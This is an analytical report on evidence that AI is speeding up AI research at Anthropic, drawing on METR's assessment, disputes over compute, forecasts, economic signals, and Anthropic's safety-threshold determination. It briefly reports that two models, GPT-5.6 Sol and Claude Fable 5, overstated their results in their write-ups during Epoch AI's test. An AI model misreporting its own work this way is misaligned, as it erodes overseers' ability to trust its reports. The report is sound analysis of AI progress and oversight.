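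Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of their evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
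| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The 95% range covers only the error in each model's score. The other analyses made different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The scores are therefore much better evidence that Anthropic sped up than of the size of the speedup.

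The result also depends on models that the public has never used. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an outsider looking only at released models could argue that there was one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

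Readers cannot check most of the rest because Anthropic redacted the bulk of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding was also redacted.

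METR has a record of disagreeing with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR depends on companies for access, and acknowledged that it could lose that access by criticising redactions. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work. The estimate is a credible expert judgment, but a published measurement that other researchers could repeat would deserve more weight.

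### How much of the speedup AI caused

Progress can speed up without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI attributed the industry's earlier speedup to reasoning models, which people invented. OpenAI's speedup came in 2024, when AI could do little research, so Anthropic may have been partly catching up. The figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included, which fits this explanation. METR offered two others: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

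METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project took METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. We get the same number by treating AI and everything else as two factors that multiply, with AI contributing 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

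2^0.8 × 2^0.2 = 1.74 × 1.15 = 2

The 80% is the most disputed number in the calculation. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that it gives AI credit for extra chips. METR ruled out training compute, which goes into the models themselves, but not research compute, which goes into testing ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

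software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a company that spends efficiently will also give them about K times as much research compute. Labour then gets 55% of the credit, and AI's share of the total speedup falls from 80% to 0.8 × 0.55 = 44%. The next table shows how much AI alone would speed up progress under each share.

| Overall speedup | AI's share is 80% | AI's share is 44% |
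|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| 2 times | 1.74 | 1.36 |
| 3 times | 2.41 | 1.62 |

Tadepalli's argument assumes that research compute does not get much more expensive as a company uses more of it. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of the post, reports that AI's share would return to 80% if every doubling of compute made the next chip cost about 2.5 times as much. The digest also quotes an Anthropic researcher who felt held back only by ideas and compute, no longer by code. That suggests extra compute would have been valuable, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the company added.

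Whether the extra compute counts as "due to AI" is partly a matter of definition, since Anthropic might not have added it if its researchers had not become faster. But the distinction matters a lot for the feedback loop. If each doubling of labour needs a doubling of research compute, the loop can run only as fast as the company gets chips. Davidson thought METR's finding ruled out the strongest claims about a compute bottleneck, because labour had sped up and compute had not. If Tadepalli is right, research compute sped up too, and the finding doesn't rule those claims out.

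### How fast the researchers would have to be

Doubling the overall rate of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. In Aschenbrenner's round numbers, computing power and better algorithms each add half an order of magnitude a year. If computing power keeps growing at that rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, adding 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, for the total to double.

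Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that algorithmic progress is two to three times faster. If labour and research compute matter equally, and only labour is growing faster than before, the speedup in labour must be the square of that, or about four to nine times. Faster researchers also use up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be speeding them up about tenfold.

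Her guess is close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence, because in its controlled trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. METR (2026) thinks developers are probably faster with AI now, but its later trial gives only very weak evidence of how much faster.

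By Amdahl's law, AI must do at least 90% of the work to make a tenfold speedup possible, no matter how fast it works. By Anthropic's count, Claude was leading 26% of research and development in August. AI can do most of the work on a project that a person leads, so the 26% figure does not rule out a tenfold speedup, but tenfold looks high. A smaller speedup would fit METR's assessment if Anthropic had added research compute.

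### Forecasts before and after the assessment

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. In the spring, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed that AI was making researchers about 1.55 times as fast. He thought a fourfold speedup of their work would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast and radically shorten his timelines. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November.

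Some evidence had suggested a larger effect. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) applied standard economic formulas to Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. He estimated that researchers were roughly 2.3 to 2.9 times as productive, but warned that AI's code may be longer than necessary or barely useful. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa notes that the company's central estimate in the private version was only just under twofold, and that it thought a higher figure, above two, was plausible. Most of the forecasters who missed the speedup had no access to the private version.

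After METR's assessment, everyone at the AI Futures Project who made a forecast expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group now also gives a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028.

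Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
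| Davidson's simple model, assuming the loop sustains itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about itself, and an error in either would move several dates at once. Some of the extrapolations also leave out any further speedup from automation, which could make their dates too late.

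The February date is the most fragile. The group got it by discarding every run of the model that did not match the 1.7 figure, which removed over 96% of runs even in the most aggressive version. When the group also required runs to show a speedup of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. A forecaster who trusted the old model should also have doubted the new figure. Suppose METR's findings were ten times as likely if AI's true effect was at least 1.7 times than if it was smaller. A 4% chance of the larger effect would rise to about 29%, so a smaller effect would still be more likely. Lifland and colleagues reasonably concluded that the model had been wrong, but they could not yet establish why.

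The revised forecast is also hard to grade, because a company will probably never have to choose between its AI systems and its staff. The group would need to name something observable, such as a leading model whose developers left every research decision to AI.

### Tests of AI working alone

METR did not find that AI could replace Anthropic's researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described early signs that it might soon. Most of the benefit seems to come from quicker experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them.

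Tests of unaided research support that account. "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are much weaker evidence about whether models can invent one.

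Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two unpublished research questions in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but the agents failed at deciding what to pursue and judging whether the answer was any good, much as the models that Epoch AI tried on its own work did.

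Companies may have better models than the ones in these tests. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on an Anthropic test of how well AI could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. That is a large gain if the test is reliable, but Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview despite being newer.

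None of this refutes METR's estimate, because AI could double a company's pace through engineering work alone, without producing good research ideas. It is stronger evidence against AI replacing researchers in 2027, since models would have to go from achieving a small fraction of the gain from a human-designed method to outperforming the best researchers within about a year. AI did improve that fast at mathematics, but there software could check the proofs immediately. Testing a training method can take days of computing, and a gain in a small experiment may disappear in a large one.

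### Whether the loop is strong enough

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published in September, Ramez Naam argues that even full automation of AI research would not set off an intelligence explosion. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the toy model, that means a g of about 0.1 to 0.2, so AI would make progress only 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's figures imply a higher g. An AI-caused speedup of 1.7 times requires a g of about 0.41, and the 1.36-times speedup from Tadepalli's lower share requires about 0.26.

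Both are above Naam's range but well below 1. The toy model assumes that today's AI has already had its full effect on the loop and that g stays fixed, and neither is likely. A model put to use last month has had little time to affect its successor, and g should rise as AI takes over more of the research, though it could also fall as improvements get harder to find. Naam's estimate now looks too low, but his conclusion could still be right.

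Davidson revised his view of all three stages after METR's report. He now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger. He raised his estimate of the link from labour to effort by less, because compute could still run short later, and his estimate of the link from effort to capability only a little. He considers this strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence for an explosion, which could "still go either way". Without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

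He also argues that anyone who accepts the speedup must believe at least one stage of the loop is stronger than they thought. If AI did not supply the extra labour, research must have become more productive for some other reason. He overlooks hiring and extra research compute, which could speed up progress without strengthening any stage of the loop.

### Public data that would decide the matter

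Research compute is the most useful missing number. Suppose Anthropic's algorithms are improving three times as fast as before. If research compute has grown at its old rate, labour must have risen 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4 times, under Greenblatt's formula. If research compute has tripled relative to its old trend, labour only needs to have tripled too. Benchmark scores could be the same in both cases, but in the first, AI is far closer to doing most of the research, and the loop depends much less on chips.

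In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. The compute figures could answer Tadepalli if companies separated the chips they use for experiments from those that train final models and serve customers. Companies would need to publish quarterly figures going back to 2024, rather than a single snapshot, along with the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability, which would show how fast their algorithms were improving. They could delay publication by six months to protect commercial secrets. Midway through METR's visit, though, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

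Researchers can gather some evidence without a company's permission. An April 2026 study in METR's *Notes* separated the improvements made by people from those made by AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. However, methods that help a small model may not help a large one.

Epoch AI's invention test would be a better check on the forecasts for 2027 if it covered more than one method. Researchers at several universities could each keep a new training method unpublished until the best public models of December 2027 had tried to match it. If there were ten such methods, and people and AI had the same computing budget, a superhuman AI researcher should exceed the human gain on most of them. A typical result below 50% of the human gain would be strong evidence that the public models, at least, had not reached that level. Companies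 could run the same test on their unreleased models and let an outside group publish the scores.

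## What money and economic growth can show

Figures about money are easier to get than figures about research. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of METR's evidence about its research, but had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. Sceptics have named a market crash or stalled revenue as signs of a plateau. Among those who expect rapid progress, *AI 2027* forecast soaring revenue, Newman listed heavy capital spending as a sign, and others have bet on very fast economic growth. All of these respond to AI capabilities only indirectly.

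| Signal | What it mainly tracks | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue | Adoption | Competition, price cuts, accounting choices |
| Their profits and losses | Finance | The cost of renting chips |
| Share prices, including a crash | Finance | Interest rates, politics |
| Data-centre investment and borrowing | Finance, and the future supply of computing power | Investors' expectations |
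| Productivity (output per hour of work) | Adoption, after a delay | The rest of the economy |
| GDP growth | Spending on AI at first, adoption later | The rest of the economy |

### The bet on a market crash

In 2025 Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, published a wager that runs to the end of 2026. Remmelt, a critic of AI companies, pays $5,000 if there is no crash. Marcus, an experienced trader and not the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pays $25,000 if there is one. Remmelt would need a 17% chance of winning to break even (5/30). A crash means that at least two of three things happen:

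| Criterion | Threshold | Revenue so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 | Below $1.6 billion for the year | About $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone |
| Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 | Below $400 million for the year | $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone, and $17 billion a year later |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue in any quarter up to the end of 2026 | Below $8.5 billion | No longer matters |

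The OpenAI figure comes from The Next Web's "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen" (November 2026). It was almost three times what it had been a year earlier, so OpenAI also passed its threshold in 2025. Neither revenue criterion can now be met, so the trader has won whatever Nvidia reports.

The bet's outcome is almost no evidence about a plateau. Both men expected AI to progress more gradually than *AI 2027* describes, so neither was betting on rapid progress. A crash also required revenue to fall by at least half, which was unlikely even if models had stopped improving, because customers could have kept paying for the models they had. If the chance of such a fall was 10% under the stall view and 3% under the rapid-progress view (both numbers are invented), the absence of a crash favours rapid progress by a factor of 97/90, or about 1.08.

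The bet does not test Remmelt's own forecast. He thought the most plausible crash was one in which investors pulled out while most subscribers kept paying, and that might not meet the bet's criteria. He and the trader had discussed using venture-capital deals and Anthropic's valuation instead, which would have come closer to what Remmelt feared, but the trader wanted to avoid measures that interest rates or tariffs could move.

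### The bet on 15% growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager from August on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The first group breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20% (60/300).

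The rule requires real GDP per person in some quarter to be at least 15% higher than in every quarter a year or more earlier. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 in a recession and then recovered to 104 in a year, that growth of almost 16% would not count, because output would be only 4% above the old peak. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems. If the first reported figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate.

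Each side presumably thinks the odds are in its favour, so the 20% may not be anyone's forecast. The fast-growth side also has a reason to hold out for good odds, because money would be worth somewhat less to people in a country that had just become 15% richer.

A win for MacAskill's side would be very strong evidence against both a stall and slow progress. A loss would be much weaker evidence for either, because AI could match top experts in the early 2030s and still need years to change how factories, hospitals and building sites work. If someone gives the growth needed for a win a 25% chance under rapid progress and a 1% chance under slow progress, seeing it would favour rapid progress by a factor of 25, but not seeing it would favour slow progress by a factor of only 1.3. Unless the growth comes early, nobody will know the result until 2034.

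### Flat revenue and better models

How strong Anthropic's third quarter looks depends on which figure is used. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue was $17 billion, 12 times that of a year earlier. But quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%. Growth also slowed in dollar terms, with the company adding about $5.4 billion of revenue, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. Even so, growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by about 4.7 in a year.

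Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It mainly blamed computing power that it had rented at short notice. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because the company's convertible notes had risen in value, which is not evidence about AI. The company also reported that price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Cheaper models are good for customers and may reflect technical progress, so revenue can understate that progress.

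OpenAI lost much more from its ordinary business. The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, while Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reported an operating loss of $13.5 billion. The adjusted figure probably excludes some costs.

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. It was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plans (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Yet in those two months OpenAI released a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about five points higher on the ECI than GPT-6 Astra.

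Competition explains much of OpenAI's flat revenue. Anthropic has won many business customers, and Google's newest model has been taking market share. Some early testers also disliked GPT-6.2, and one would not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming. Similarly, when Epoch AI tried the models on its own work, GPT-6.2 Astra did much worse than Claude Fable 5.2 despite a similar ECI score. The flat revenue may therefore be a sign that OpenAI's latest benchmark gains were worth little to customers, but it is poor evidence about AI as a whole. The combined revenue of all the leading developers would be a better test of adoption, because it changes little when a customer moves from one to another.

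Even the total would depend on how companies count, because "annualised revenue" has no standard definition. According to Landymore, OpenAI combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products. In September many outlets reported OpenAI's figure as $70 billion. Axios (October 2026), in "OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported", explained that the $70 billion counted sales through partners in full. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, says AI shares fell on the news, although the models were no less capable than before.

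Share prices are an even noisier signal. They fell again on 4 December, partly because of the report that OpenAI's revenue was flat and partly because Nvidia's chief executive had just testified before a Senate committee.

### Growth and productivity

The AI boom has had little effect on US output so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, but has raised GDP by only about 0.3% because most of the equipment is imported. Rising share prices also make people feel richer and spend more, which brings the total effect to about 0.6%.

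Both figures measure the effect of spending on AI, and neither includes anything AI produces. If every AI model had stopped improving in January while construction went on, the estimates would be much the same. GDP would not show the end of the boom very clearly either. In Furman's simulation, a reversal takes about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second, which is well short of a recession. Furman cautions that this result comes from only one economic model.

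Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with less confidence. It cites an estimate that rising share prices accounted for about half of the growth in US consumer spending in 2025. Losing that contribution would probably not make the economy shrink, but a disorderly fall in the markets could do further damage.

Productivity is closer to what we want to know, because it should rise when AI helps people get more done. In "Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...", the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported growth at the low end of the past two years' range. The best ECI score rose by 20 points between January and November, so productivity growth should have sped up if it closely followed capability.

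Slow adoption is the most likely reason that AI hasn't clearly raised productivity growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Productivity growth picked up in recent years, but mostly before generative AI had spread. Furman sees signs of a small gain from AI, but calls them "debatable and not large".

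Even a real productivity gain from AI would be hard to see in national figures. Suppose AI makes firms that produce a tenth of US output 10% more productive over three years. That would raise national productivity by 1%, or about a third of a percentage point a year, which other changes could easily hide. Low productivity growth is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but very weak evidence that AI has stopped improving.

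### How much progress comes from added compute

Spending on chips is more directly tied to AI capability. If progress depends on companies using ever more compute, progress should slow when they stop paying for more.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the contribution of compute from that of better algorithms. They used the method behind the ECI, on a different scale, with this formula:

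C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability, F is the compute used to train it, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models that Meta trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have given about 0.3 of that. Added compute therefore accounts for roughly 45% of the progress. But the figure for algorithms could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so compute's share could be anywhere from about 10% to about 80%.

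*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives a higher figure, attributing 80–90% of the differences in performance among leading models to training compute. The two figures are not quite comparable, because this one concerns why some models are better than others, not how fast the best would improve on fixed compute. Algorithms matter much more among smaller models, where some developers get the same result with as little as 1/61 of the compute others use.

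Some progress in algorithms also depends on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design. In small experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the older design's compute to reach a modest standard, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. The move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains up to 2023 that could be reconstructed. With little compute, most of those gains would have been far smaller. The result relies on extrapolation from tiny models and does not cover reasoning training.

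Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks it makes little difference to the feedback loop in AI research. He guesses that companies measure their algorithms every few months, and compute grows little between measurements. He asks companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the strongest link. In their model, compute trains the models and also limits the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Time horizons then grow in proportion to compute:

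growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Here c is a constant, and both growth rates are logarithmic. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does that of time horizons. By this formula, under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033. That is four years later than if compute kept growing at its old rate.

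The model assumes that research labour, whether human or AI, does not limit progress. METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without a matching rise in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the model. The model could still hold if compute for experiments grew much faster than before, as Tadepalli suspects it did.

### What a fall in investment would do

The growth of compute can slow without a crash in investment. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing power added each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total grew 2.6 times in a year, so about 62% of it is less than a year old. If companies added only as much next year as this year, the total would grow just 1.6 times, which is half the current rate on a logarithmic scale.

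The next table shows how this could affect the best ECI score, starting from its usual gain of 14 points a year. The third column uses the 45% share from Ho and colleagues, and the last uses the proportional rule from Whitfill and colleagues.

| New computing power next year, compared with this year | Total after a year | ECI gain, 45% share | ECI gain, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times as much | 2.5 times | 14 points | 14 points |
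| The same | 1.6 times | 11 points | 7 points |
| Half | 1.3 times | 9 points | 4 points |
| None | No growth | 8 points | 0 points |

These figures assume that no chips wear out and that developers keep using the same share of the total for research and training. Developers could lessen the effect by moving chips from serving customers to research and training, or by using chips more efficiently. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, much faster than raw computing power did. Flat dollar spending would also have a milder effect than the second row shows, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar.

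Investment has not fallen yet. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than the railway or telecoms booms. Much of the money is borrowed. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's total. Their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread.

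Weak revenue is a bad measure of AI progress, but it could still slow that progress. If it led investors to lower their expectations, companies would find it harder to borrow for chips. The effect would take time. Anthropic has already committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing. Forlini reports that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion this year, so its money would last almost three years at that rate. But OpenAI is already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

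The amount of computing power companies add each quarter is a better early warning than revenue or share prices. If they add no more in the last quarter of 2027 than in the last quarter of 2026, progress will probably be slower in 2028, unless AI's own contribution to research makes up the difference. If high interest rates had held back the additions, progress could recover once borrowing became cheaper, as Leicht expected of any pause. The stall view would have much stronger support if companies had cut back because larger training runs no longer produced better models.

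## Safety thresholds set in advance and what followed

AI companies have made threshold commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if AI reaches a stated indicator. Forecasters argue about some of these indicators, but people who disagree about the pace of progress can still agree on a commitment. A sceptic who expects progress to stall gives up little by promising strict security for AI that automates research, because they expect never to have to act on the promise.

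### From if-then commitments to safety frameworks

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, popularised if-then commitments in "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction" (2024). Developers who make such a commitment agree that if a model has a particular dangerous ability, they must have particular protections in place, and will delay development or release until those protections are ready.

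Anthropic adopted a policy along these lines in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of ability and the protections each would require, and committed the company to pausing. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

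Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, supported the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on LessWrong, he wrote that he expected some people to be upset about the loss of hard commitments, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. He is right, but a promise that a company can withdraw when competition is fierce offers little assurance when people need it most.

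OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks. The table compares what the three companies have written about the pace of progress and the automation of research, using OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Threshold for pace | Threshold for automation | Attached action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Security, monitoring and alignment work; a delay only in certain competitive situations |
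| OpenAI | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than the historical rate because of AI | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Tighter security, and a safety review before wide use inside or outside the company |

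A twofold speedup is about enough to cross Anthropic's threshold but falls far short of OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold speedup. OpenAI's threshold triggers the strictest action, but it is much less likely to be reached soon.

### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, says that "dramatic acceleration" has happened if two conditions hold:

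- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

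Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, the combined gain in a year would be 9² = 81 times.

The July revision also covers a case that matters for anyone expecting a plateau. AI might do most of Anthropic's research while improvements become so hard to find that progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because the trend might continue at the same pace.

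That is a reasonable rule for detecting a runaway feedback loop. But during a plateau, Anthropic could hand most of its research to AI without meeting the threshold, as long as AI could not replace the staff completely. People might still lose track of what the AI was doing.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traced how Anthropic's statements changed over two weeks as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. The table also covers Anthropic's August risk report, Ajeya Cotra's assessment and the training delay.

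| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that leading indicators point to a speedup "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that it has missed an acceleration in this way before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 6 November | Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold |
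| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |
| 30 November | Dario Amodei announces a delay in training the next model |

Anthropic's statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, although they appear to contradict each other, because the system card covered only Mythos 5.2 and the filing covered the company's overall pace. A system card is a document about a model's abilities and safety that companies publish when they release the model.

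Cotra relied on METR's public findings because she had not seen the unredacted report. METR's staff had seen it and were less certain about the summer. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

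### A fine line and rough measurements

METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the August report implied a speedup of 1.97. The public version's "less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate, but METR thought it understated the acceleration. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, deciding whether the speedup has reached 2 depends on judgment, even though an exact threshold looks objective.

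The choice of baseline can matter even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models improved by 10 points a year in 2024, by 14 in 2025 without significant help from AI, and by 24 in 2026. The 2026 pace is 2.4 times that of 2024 but only 1.7 times that of 2025. Under the policy, the choice between these baselines would depend on whether the 2025 pace lasted for three generations of models. This problem could arise in practice, because Anthropic was fairly confident in August that its 2025 speedup had come from factors other than AI.

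The standard for attribution is looser. Anthropic only has to find it plausible that AI contributed substantially to doubling the pace, even if AI didn't double it alone. METR's guess of an 80% share for AI easily meets that standard, but people could reasonably disagree about whether Tadepalli's 44% is "substantial". A loose standard makes sense for an early warning, because researchers could take years to separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips.

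### Who decided, and on what evidence

Anthropic wrote the threshold, made the forecasts and decided that it had met the threshold. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing its risks with those from other developers.

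Anthropic writes in the policy that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. For now, outsiders can review Anthropic's reports but cannot overrule the company.

Outsiders also had little information with which to judge the determination. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages two days later. In the filing, Anthropic did not name the future models or give the size or timing of the speedup it expected from them. It had also redacted its forecasts of future models' scores from METR's public report. Readers could not check the forecasts behind the decision, although METR could examine the acceleration that had already happened.

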